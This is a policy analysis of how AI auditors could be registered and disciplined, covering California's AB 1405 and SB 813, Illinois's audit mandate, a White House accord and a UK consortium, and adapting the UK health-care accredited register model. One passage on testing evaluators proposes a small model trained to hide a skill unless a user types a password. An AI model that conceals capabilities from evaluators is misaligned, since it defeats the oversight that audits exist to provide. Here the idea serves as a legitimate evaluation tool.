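In June 2026 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, initially for a year, to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. BCS leads the consortium. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards expert Adam Leon Smith joined as individuals. The trade association techUK leads a separate group that advises on behalf of industry.

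These members know a lot about standards and professional bodies, but some have a stake in the result. BSI sells certification, for example, and BCS could end up running the register.

The consortium has divided its work into five parts.

| Workstream | What it should produce in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that AI assurance requires |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registration |
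| Information access | Requirements for the information that clients should give assurance providers |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on fitting British credentials with foreign ones |
| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations for making AI assurance a recognised profession |

BCS calls a register "a likely mechanism" for showing that practitioners follow the code, but the consortium has not committed to one. The fifth workstream has yet to consider whether certification or registration would be better.

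The plan doesn't mention an outside body to oversee the register either, although UKAS could accredit whoever assesses the candidates.

Progress by September 2026 was modest. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work was under way on the code of ethics, the skills framework and the information requirements, and the department was still supporting the consortium. But the field had no agreed skills framework or professional body to uphold standards. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise when it opened.

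The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to make assurance claims easier to compare. The centre's work could matter as much as the register's, because a disciplinary panel can judge an auditor's test more fairly if it can compare the test with an accepted measurement.

### California's compulsory register

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom cited "concerns raised in recent incidents" and called on the federal government to regulate AI nationally.

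The first law, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If one of them hired a firm in 2029 to check its compliance, AB 1405 would require the firm to register, even if the developer had no legal duty to have the audit. An earlier draft of the bill covered only audits that state law required.

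An evaluator who tests whether a chatbot can help hackers probably falls outside the definition, because the test examines the model rather than the company's controls. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report would be harder to classify, since it considered both. The agency can write regulations and may need to settle such cases.

AB 1405 bans unregistered people from auditing AI, as a licensing law would, but it requires very little of the proof of competence that a licence usually requires. An applicant supplies its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about accuracy. The law sets no examination or minimum experience, and it doesn't tell the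 agency to assess the quality of the procedure.

An earlier draft also required the procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether the firm's audits followed recognised standards, and required the firm to supply documents supporting its claims. Both versions would have let firms redact trade secrets.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards, where suitable ones exist, and use a team with the right skills for each audit. The agency can add its own professional standards, including on competence, so the requirements may be stricter by the time the register opens.

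Each auditor will get a number and must display it in advertisements for covered audits. The agency's website must state prominently that California doesn't endorse the auditors it lists. The law doesn't require advertisements to include this disclaimer, so some buyers will probably take the number as a sign of state approval.

### Independence and discipline under AB 1405

The law is stricter about independence than about competence. A registered auditor may not:

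- audit a system, process or assessment that it materially designed, built or operated for the client
- audit a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit

Individual auditors also cannot seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Under the signed law they can start the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient. The client still chooses the auditor, and reasonable payment doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

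AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe anything the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. Under a rule like this, New York's bias auditors would have had to explain how missing data limited their results. But the bill requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, so a job applicant or an insurer may never see it.

Any member of the public can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can choose whether to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It can also refer the case to the state's Attorney General.

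The law sets no fines of its own, but removal would be a severe penalty, because the auditor would have to stop doing covered audits.

AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to inspect audits, so the agency will depend heavily on complaints. An audit firm's own employees will often know most about bad work, and the law bans firms from silencing or punishing those who report it. Auditors must also keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would help an investigator reopen an old audit. But the agency doesn't have to publish complaints, so a buyer could look up an auditor and not learn that several former clients had reported it.

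Licensed accountants have to register, but the law counts them as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. The same applies to the contents of their audit reports, provided the reports cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

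Accountants can already lose their licences, so this approach avoids some duplication. But the required standards were not written for AI, and an accountant can follow strict rules on independence without knowing how to test a model.

The register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, several times what the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) spends on its accredited registers programme. The fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost was $5 million a year and 200 auditors registered, each would have to pay $25,000 a year to cover it in full. A large consultancy could easily afford that, but a two-person audit firm might leave the market. The state could charge less and pay the difference itself.

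### California's voluntary designation

The second law, SB 813, creates a more selective, optional status for auditors. The Government Operations Agency can designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. Universities and non-profits can qualify as well as companies. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

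According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants will submit their qualifications along with the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest.

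An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rule bans the most direct financial pressure, but an IVO could still favor the company in the hope of being hired again. That incentive is harder to write into a contract or to prove.

The agency's procedures for suspension must cover misleading statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cyber security. Covering security lapses would be useful for frontier evaluators, who hold developers' secrets. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It can redact sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

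Nobody has to hire an IVO. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law. The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies a reason to buy good audits without promising them protection, which makes it safer than the legal safe harbour in an early draft. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that draft would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise.

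That draft was also closer in structure to an accredited register. The state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for renewable three-year terms, and those bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. It differed from a register of auditors in that the bodies would have assessed the models rather than the people who audit them.

A later draft would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The commission would have developed standards for AI auditors to use, and procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also describes a plan for an "advanced" safety standard for systems that went well beyond the minimum. Lawmakers dropped the commission and both levels of standard on 24 August 2026, about two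 weeks before Newsom signed the law.

### The arguments over California's laws

Omidyar Network (2026), which makes philanthropic grants and investments and supported the two laws, called them "complementary measures" for AI safety and accountability. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that outside audits had recently emerged as a way to build trust in AI systems.

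Some auditors also wanted the register. Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, told lawmakers that AB 1405 could strengthen trust by setting clear criteria for auditors' independence and conduct. His firm could gain from a law that made its competitors meet those criteria or leave the market. Still, his support contrasts with the 2022 survey, in which accrediting auditors was a low priority for the field.

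The main objections came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the hiring-software company Workday. In a letter opposing an early version of AB 1405, BSA (2025) argued that AI auditing was immature and lacked comprehensive standards, enough resources and a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct.

All three gaps were real, but the last is partly an argument for a register, which is one way to create a framework for conduct. The alliance preferred impact assessments, in which companies study the risks of their own systems. These are cheaper and can happen earlier in development, but they rely on the company to check itself.

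The alliance makes a better case in its letter against SB 813, objecting that the law doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, hold accreditation or show independent validation of its methods (BSA, 2026). The state's designation would still make an IVO look credible to customers and courts. Critics of the Society of Homeopaths' accreditation had the same worry. The criticism applies even more strongly to AB 1405, which has lower entry requirements and makes registration compulsory.

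The agency could answer much of this criticism by writing strict criteria. The alliance would prefer the agency to rely on ISO standards and existing accreditation, so that auditors don't need a different credential in each state. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, but it doesn't have to accept them. ISO accreditation would be a sensible test of an auditor's record-keeping and impartiality, but it would be a poor test of their skill at dangerous-capability evaluations.

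The alliance also warned that companies might feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves from lawsuits. It asked for a clause barring the use of a missing audit to establish fault. The signed law provides only that breaking a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Some companies will probably buy audits defensively, and whether that helps or does harm depends on how good the audits are.

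Finally, the alliance objected to California preparing to approve auditors before it had decided which private uses of AI needed an audit. Illinois has taken these steps in the opposite order.

### Illinois orders the audit first

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a safety law for frontier AI developers. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, but the three are otherwise very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

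Illinois's AI safety law puts most of its obligations on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits don't begin until 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditor must be an independent third party and check the developer's compliance. The law requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so much of the audit will probably compare a company's conduct with its own promises. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that had committed itself to specific tests. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

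Critics often say the Illinois law requires audits from a profession that doesn't exist yet, and they are largely right. The gaps that the Business Software Alliance listed in California also affect Illinois, and very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. McNerney's office calls California's SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, so Illinois developers will probably have no list of auditors approved by their own state. California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register may not open until a year later.

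But professions often grow because someone has to buy their services. Illinois also left about 18 months between the signing of the law and the start of audits. That is enough time for existing evaluators to hire staff, though probably not for a new profession to agree on standards and set up a disciplinary system.

New York City's 2021 hiring law created demand for audits without controlling who did them. The law produced a supply of auditors, but employers had no official list or disciplinary record that would help them avoid careless ones.

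Illinois will have fewer audits to oversee because few developers have revenues above $500 million, so officials could read every report. But a bad audit would matter more, since one frontier model can reach far more people than one employer's hiring tool.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on the safety of their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

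The accord set no deadlines at first, but the White House published some in early December, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

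The companies have no deadline for completing the audits, so a company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December and not receive the first findings until years later.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. It has no rules on independence or conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. The accord wouldn't prevent this, whereas AB 1405 would stop a registered auditor from assessing controls it had designed. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry rules would suit her business, but the gap she describes is hard to dispute.

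Anthropic could presumably meet its commitment by using Accenture, its embedded evaluator. The accord lets Anthropic decide for itself whether the two companies' other business ties matter.

Short deadlines make the problem worse. Six of the richest AI companies were looking for auditors in the same month, in a field with few qualified people and no official register. They will probably choose firms they already know. Once those firms have learned how each developer works, they will have an advantage over newcomers. A handful of firms may already dominate the market by the time a register opens in 2029.

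### Who checks the people who keep the list?

The table compares the schemes by who controls the auditors. California's two laws have separate rows because an auditor can register without becoming an IVO.

| Scheme | Must auditors join? | Who keeps the list? | Who checks the keeper? | Who can remove an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's planned register | No | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
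| California, AB 1405 | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | Government Operations Agency | No separate oversight body | The agency, though the Board of Accountancy investigates licensed accountants |
| California, SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | No separate oversight body | The agency |
| Illinois frontier AI law | No register | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House accord | No register | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
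| New York City hiring law | No register | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

None of these schemes has an oversight body above the register. California came closest with the commission that lawmakers removed in August. It would have written the rules for striking auditors off a register that another part of the government kept. Under the signed laws, a single agency writes the rules, keeps the register and decides which auditors to remove.

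A government that keeps the list itself arguably doesn't need an overseer. The PSA exists partly because professional bodies may protect their own members, which a state agency has less reason to do. Voters and courts can also hold an agency to account. But even an unbiased agency can neglect its work. A check by the State Comptroller, who doesn't answer to New York City, revealed that the city was enforcing its hiring law weakly.

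## Which AI auditors could an accredited register cover, and how would it run?

No published proposal appears to apply the British health-care scheme by name to AI auditors. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) focuses on how health care uses AI. Its *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026) describes meetings with regulators and accredited registers about AI in the professions they cover, and research into what patients expect. Anyone designing a register of AI auditors therefore has to borrow from health care, financial audit and a new British register for firms that check companies' sustainability reports.

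### Matching the control to the risk

The PSA has a method for deciding how tightly to control an occupation, which the Professional Standards Authority's *Right-touch assurance* (2016) sets out in two stages. Assessors begin with the dangers of the work itself and give it three scores:

- **Intervention:** how complex and hazardous the activity is
- **Context:** where the work happens and how much oversight there is
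- **Agency:** how far the people affected can protect their own interests

They plot the scores on three axes that start from one point, then connect the plotted scores to make a triangle. The triangle's shape shows where the danger is greatest, and its area gives a rough total.

An independent panel then considers the circumstances around the work, including how many practitioners and service users there are and what other controls, such as supervision, are available. It also considers how each form of control would affect cost, supply and innovation, what harmful side effects it might have, and how much reassurance the public and employers need. The panel recommends a point on a scale from employers' own controls, through voluntary registration, to licensing, and the government makes the decision.

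The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) first tried the method in 2016 on a new role, the nursing associate (*Interim report on oversight of nursing associates*, 2016). It is now applying the method to NHS healthcare science staff for Scottish ministers (British Society of Audiology, *Right-Touch Assurance (RTA) Assessment for Healthcare Science*, 2026). The PSA expects other sectors to have their own scales (*Right-touch regulation*, 2025), so AI auditing could use the method with different steps.

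By design, the method leaves out whether an occupation is ready for regulation. If a panel recommends a licence, a lack of agreed standards affects only how soon licensing can start. So the main argument against licensing AI auditors, that they have no agreed standards, would be a reason to delay a licence but not to reject it.

The triangle's area can mislead. If the three scores are a, b and c, the area is proportional to

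ab + bc + ca

An occupation that scores 5, 1 and 1 gets a total of 11, while one that scores 3, 2 and 2 gets 16. The first therefore looks safer, even though it has one extreme danger and the second has three moderate ones. A panel should look at the individual scores as well as the total.

### Three kinds of auditor

The scores below are invented, on a scale of one to five, and a real panel would need evidence for each of them.

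| | Bias auditor of hiring tools | Auditor of AI management systems | Evaluator of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Context | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Agency | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ab + bc + ca | 32 | 16 | 65 |

A bias auditor's calculations are fairly simple, but the client pays for them and few outsiders check them. Job applicants can't choose the auditor and may not know that one exists. But an inspector can recalculate the results from saved records, and applicants can still sue for discrimination. Requiring a licence could drive out small firms and stop journalists from testing hiring tools without permission. An accredited register would probably be enough if it repeated some of its members' audits. Where the law requires a bias audit, lawmakers could also require a registered auditor to do it.

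An auditor of AI management systems usually works for a certifier, and accreditation bodies already check many certifiers and watch their auditors at work. The Professional Standards Authority advises regulators to step in only when controls closer to the risk can't manage it. A register would add little for auditors at accredited certifiers except a disciplinary record that follows them between employers. Auditors at unaccredited certifiers would benefit more from a register, but they already find clients without outside approval.

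Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are the hardest case. The PSA's paper says that regulating genetic counsellors would be disproportionate because there are fewer than 200 of them. Frontier evaluators are also a small group, so a panel that followed this reasoning might recommend light control. The method measures scale by counting practitioners and the people who use their services, and an evaluator's clients are only a handful of developers. But a bad evaluation puts the general public at risk, so a panel that didn't count everyone at risk would badly underestimate the danger.

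Suppose one evaluation in ten is careless, and a good register reduces that to one in 25. If developers commission ten release evaluations a year, the chance of at least one careless evaluation falls from about 65% to about 34%. The same improvement would help a lot in hiring audits, where the register could find and correct many of the remaining errors. But if a careless evaluation of a frontier model leads to disaster, a complaint afterwards is too late.

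A voluntary register is too weak to be the main safeguard for frontier releases, because an evaluator it expelled could keep telling developers that their models were safe. The law would need to specify who can run the tests that decide whether a company may release a dangerous model, and a government institute should run some of those tests itself. Researchers could still test models for other purposes without permission. The register would supply some of the approved evaluators, but the legal requirement would be the main safeguard.

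### What should a registered auditor know?

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI, work on standards, or train and certify others. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work needs technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and an understanding of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and how to apply it. They also thought that few people would have deep expertise in all three, so a team of specialists would do better than several generalists.

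They also disagreed about what an audit is. Some with backgrounds in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word for work with defined standards and consequences. Others used it as shorthand when talking to clients. A register would have to define the word before it could discipline anyone for calling a short consultation an audit.

Auditors also need different skills for different AI systems. One interviewee said methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, so a person could qualify in technical testing, for example, without qualifying in law. They warn that someone with a general certificate might wrongly believe it qualified them to approve a system in medicine or finance.

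Each register entry should list the kinds of audit the auditor may sign, such as bias tests of hiring tools or hacking tests of AI agents. But each extra category would need its own examiners, and a long list would confuse buyers. A new register could start with bias audits, which outsiders can check most easily.

Experienced auditors may not want to join a register. One interviewee said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and didn't need another certificate. If they don't join, the credential could become a sign that its holder is a beginner. A register could make joining easier for them by assessing their past audits, which would also be better evidence of their ability than an examination.

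### People, firms or both?

Health registers list individuals, but in AI auditing it is the firm that signs the contract, negotiates access to the system and often decides what the client may publish. A register of individuals could punish an auditor for bad terms her employer had agreed to before she joined the project.

The UK government faced the same choice between registering firms, individuals or both when it planned a voluntary register for sustainability assurance, in which outsiders check what companies report about matters such as climate risk. The Department for Business and Trade's *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability-related financial disclosures* (2026) summarises 99 responses to the plan. Fifty-seven respondents agreed that both should be able to register, and eight disagreed. Some respondents doubted that people working alone could meet the same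 quality-management standards as firms. The government decided to begin with firms and consider individuals later.

Respondents' most common suggestion for making firms accountable was that the register should also name the responsible individuals at each firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) already does this for auditors of Britain's most important companies.

Registering both firms and individuals would suit AI audits. If a register listed only firms, an auditor who had falsified results could move to another firm with a clean record, and the owners of a disgraced firm could close it and open another. If it listed only individuals, a firm could keep offering clients the same bad contracts. With both on the register, the firm would be responsible for access, contracts and quality checks, and a named person would be responsible for each report. Someone working alone would register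 as both, ideally for one fee. Academics who publish audits but don't sell them could register as individuals.

### The credentials that exist

The Institute of Science and Technology (IST), a British professional body, opened registers for AI practitioners in October 2023 and describes its scheme as the first of its kind. The lowest of its three grades is typically for people with one year's experience, and the highest for those with a master's-level qualification and about five years' experience. Registrants pay £50 to £150 a year on top of IST membership, accept a code of conduct, keep their skills up to date and confirm every year that they are still practising.

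These registers cover people who work with AI in any role. Someone could reach the highest grade by building excellent hiring software without ever having audited any. IST promises employers and the public "verified trust" in its registrants, but in describing the scheme it doesn't mention a searchable list of them, a way for outsiders to complain or a power to expel registrants. An employer would need to ask IST about all three before relying on the grade.

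Groves and colleagues report that BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. Training and a code are a good start, but a register also needs a way for the public to look people up and someone who can remove them. BABL AI also sells audits, so if it ran a register it would be judging complaints against its competitors. The PSA's standards require registers to identify and manage conflicts of interest, and an AI overseer should require the same.

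ISACA, a professional body that certifies auditors of computer systems, could contribute as well. The British consortium laying the groundwork for an AI assurance profession plans to consider existing frameworks in cyber security, data science and internal audit, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. That should save it from starting from scratch. An internal auditor already knows how to keep records and resist pressure from managers, and mainly needs to learn how AI systems fail.

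### Health standards in AI terms

Most of the PSA's standards would work for AI auditors with small changes. The ones below would need the most translation.

| Professional Standards Authority standard | What an AI register could require |
|---|---|
| Guidance for practitioners | Auditors choose their own tests, and each report states who chose them, which version of the system they tested and what they could not see |
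| The public register | Each entry shows the person's firm, the kinds of audit they may sign and any restrictions |
| Entry to the register | Candidates audit a system with known faults, whatever degree they hold |
| False claims | The register acts against members who use its logo for kinds of audit outside their entry |
| Continuing suitability | Auditors take a new practical test whenever methods in their field change substantially |
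| Concerns | Anyone can complain, including job applicants and the auditor's own colleagues, and investigators can read the audit file |
| Public interest | The register shows that its members' methods find the faults they are meant to find |

AI auditors also need a rule on independence from clients, which the health standards lack. The DRCF found in 2024 that many assurance providers also offer to fix the weaknesses they find. A firm that sells a repair and then audits the repaired system has a reason to say the repair worked. The register could let firms do either job for a client, but not both on the same system.

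### Does the audit find what it claims to find?

A register could test auditors with a blind trial. Suppose the overseer prepares 50 versions of a hiring tool and plants bias in 20 of them. An auditor tests all 50 without knowing which are biased, and flags 16 of the 20 biased versions and three of the 30 fair ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. With only 20 biased versions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the overseer would want a larger trial before ranking auditors.

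Buyers can also use these rates to judge how far to trust an audit result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hiring tools on sale are biased and auditors use this method on all of them. They will flag 80 of the biased tools and 90 of the fair ones. More than half of their warnings will be wrong, so a buyer should look more closely at a flagged tool before abandoning it. Of the 830 tools that pass, 20 will be biased, so a pass cuts the buyer's risk of choosing a biased tool from 10% to about 2.4%.

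Planted bias may be easier to find than real bias, and auditors could learn to pass the trial without getting better at auditing. The overseer would have to keep changing the planted faults. It could also include in the trial older tools that investigators later proved to be discriminatory.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need a different trial because nobody knows everything a frontier model can do. Researchers could train a small model to hide a skill unless the user types a password, then ask candidates to draw out the skill without the password. Candidates who failed would probably struggle with a frontier model too. Those who passed might still miss something in a larger model, but the trial would be better evidence of their ability than a CV.

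Trials like these would also supply some of the evidence that a public interest test requires. Without it, an overseer could repeat the mistake of the original health-care scheme, which accredited homeopaths without assessing whether homeopathy worked.

### Who would oversee the register?

The PSA can't accredit a general register of AI auditors under present law, because the *Health and Social Care Act 2012* limits it to health and social care registers. A register of people who check AI used on patients might conceivably qualify, since the scheme already includes clinical technologists, but a register of people who audit hiring tools would not. The PSA also offers consultancy, so it could probably advise an AI overseer without a change in the law.

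| Candidate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new statutory body | Parliament could let it demand audit files and challenge lenient decisions | It needs a new law, and the field may be too small to pay for it |
| UKAS, the national accreditation body | It already accredits bodies that certify AI management systems and their auditors | Its standards don't test whether an audit does any good |
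| A chartered council, like the UK Cyber Security Council | It can start without an Act of Parliament | If it keeps the register itself, nobody oversees it |

Setting up a statutory body could take years. For sustainability assurance, the government had planned to put the FRC on a new legal footing and have it run the register. It then dropped the bill that would have done this and asked the FRC to start an interim register without legislation.

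Starting without legislation is quicker, but it doesn't guarantee a useful register. In January 2026 the Department for Business and Trade said that the FRC would validate information about practitioners' skills and open the interim sustainability assurance register by the middle of the year. By late July the register was still in development, and the FRC did not plan to assess the firms it listed, according to *The UK's new voluntary sustainability assurance register expected later in 2026* (2026) by ICAS, a Scottish accountancy body. The register will help companies find a provider, but many readers will probably assume that the regulator has approved the firms on it. An AI register shouldn't issue a quality mark until somebody has assessed the auditors who will display it.

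UKAS has some support. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted it to oversee AI assurance, and some respondents to the sustainability consultation wanted the FRC to use the existing accreditation system instead of duplicating it. UKAS would be good at checking whether a register examines candidates fairly and consistently, but it has much less experience of deciding whether a disciplinary panel was too lenient with an auditor.

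The most practical arrangement would probably be for a professional body to keep the register, UKAS to check how it assesses candidates, and a small independent panel to review its rules and disciplinary decisions. The government would have to pay for the panel at first, because a few hundred auditors couldn't. The law that stops the PSA from intervening in individual cases applies only to the PSA, so the register could agree by contract to let the panel send back decisions it found too lenient. This would give the panel a power that the health-care scheme lacks, without a new Act of Parliament. But the register could end the contract if it disliked the panel's decisions, which is a good reason to put the arrangement into law eventually.

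### A complaint about a favourable report

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants. The developer runs 20 bias checks on the software, which does well on 14 and badly on six. The developer then gives a registered auditor a list of six checks, all from the 14 with good results. She repeats them correctly and signs a report stating that she found no evidence of bias. If she had picked six of the 20 at random, the chance of getting only checks with good results would have been less than 8%.

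An employer buys the software, and one of its analysts notices that it ranks older applicants unusually low and complains to the register. The complaint depends partly on luck, because many employers have no such analyst and a rejected applicant would have seen only her own result. The auditor's report is also accurate about what it covers. If it doesn't state who chose the checks, the analyst may conclude that the auditor was unlucky rather than careless.

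The register's staff must decide whether she broke a rule. If the code of conduct bans only false statements, she didn't, and the case ends. If the register added a rule about choosing tests after she signed the report, she can fairly object to being judged by it. Respondents to the sustainability consultation made the same point about applying new standards to old work. The rule about choosing tests therefore has to be in the code when the register opens.

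Investigators next ask the firm for the audit file. The firm replies that its contract with the developer forbids it to share anything. The register can't give orders to the developer, which isn't a member. It could expel the firm for refusing to cooperate, but it still wouldn't know what happened. To avoid this, the register should require its members' audit contracts to let investigators and the overseer read the file under a duty of confidentiality. Some developers will refuse such a contract and hire an unregistered auditor.

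In this case the contract has the clause. The file contains the developer's list of six checks and no sign that the auditor asked whether there were others. It doesn't contain the six bad results, because the developer never sent them. The investigators can't run all 20 checks themselves, because the developer has replaced the software since the audit and won't supply the old version. Although they can't prove that the developer hid anything, they can prove that the auditor let it choose her tests and didn't mention this in her report, which is enough to show that she broke the rule.

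Emails in the file show that a partner at the firm accepted the developer's list to win the contract. A register of individuals might have punished only the auditor who signed. Because this register also covers firms, its panel can act against both the auditor and the firm. For the next year, another registered auditor must approve her choice of tests. The firm must correct the report and show the register its next ten audit contracts. If the emails had shown that the auditor knew about the six bad results, the panel should have expelled her for dishonesty.

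The panel also has to decide what to publish. The developer argues that naming its software would reveal confidential business information. But if the decision names only the auditor, other employers will keep relying on the report. The register should publish the name and version of the software and the fault in the audit, and leave out technical details that competitors could use. It should also say that it hasn't found the software to be biased, because nobody has tested that properly.

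The auditor could resign before the hearing and go on selling audits without the quality mark. The *Health and Social Care Act 2012* allows the PSA to set criteria for publishing the names of people who have left a register, voluntarily or not. An AI register could use a similar rule to record that an auditor left during an investigation, and it could finish the case without them.

The analyst thinks a year of supervision is too lenient and writes to the overseer. In the health-care scheme, the overseer could review how the register handles such cases but couldn't change the decision in this one. A panel with a contractual power to send cases back could ask the register to reconsider. That would work only if the overseer could read the same file and had someone who understood bias testing. Otherwise it would probably defer to the register's experts, who may know the auditor personally.

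The published decision might help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, but she would first have to find out that the software had ranked her.

### Would the established firms write the rules?

Many of the people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought their own organisation was the best one to certify auditors, and several said the same about developing standards. One interviewee thought the requirements for auditing large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act were so demanding that the four largest accounting firms had taken most of the market.

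A register that is formally open to all can still exclude some specialists through the standard it requires members to follow. The British government wanted its sustainability register to be open to every profession, and 74 of the 99 respondents agreed. But it also proposed that members should follow a standard written by a body that sets standards for accountants. Some respondents warned that this could keep out specialists who already work to ISO standards.

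A register of AI auditors needs practitioners' help because few other people know enough to write the technical rules. It can limit their control by giving lay members a majority on its board and requiring the overseer to approve any change to the entry rules. A practical test also helps, because newcomers can show their competence by finding planted faults, even if they have never worked for a large firm. The register should publish how many applicants it rejects from small and large firms. If small firms did well in the blind trials but still had trouble getting in, the overseer would have good reason to suspect that the rules were protecting large firms from competition.

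### Would registers compete by being lenient?

A register depends on its members' fees. Suppose one has 300 auditors who each pay £500 a year, and it starts repeating their audits. If 60 of them take their fees to a less strict register that doesn't repeat audits, the first register loses £30,000 a year, a fifth of its income, and still has to pay for the repeat audits.

The PSA limits this problem in health care by setting minimum standards and expecting registers to respect one another's expulsions. An overseer of AI audit registers should do both, and should also stop auditors from changing registers during an investigation. But registers can still compete by doing no more than the minimum. The overseer could discourage this by running the blind trials itself, with the same planted faults for every register, and publishing the results. Buyers could then see whether one register's members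 missed far more bias than another's.

Allowing only one register would remove competition between registers, and the field is probably too small for more at first. But established firms would then have only one set of rules to capture, and an auditor the register wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply, so she would need a right of appeal to the overseer. The overseer could allow a second register later if it used the same trials.

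The overseer would have no power over a register that, like the main British press regulator, never sought accreditation. Respondents to the sustainability consultation had a similar worry about a two-tier market, in which unregistered providers keep operating without oversight and customers are confused about the difference. A government department or an insurer can refuse to accept reports from outside the accredited scheme, but an employer that only wants a favourable report may prefer an unaccredited register.
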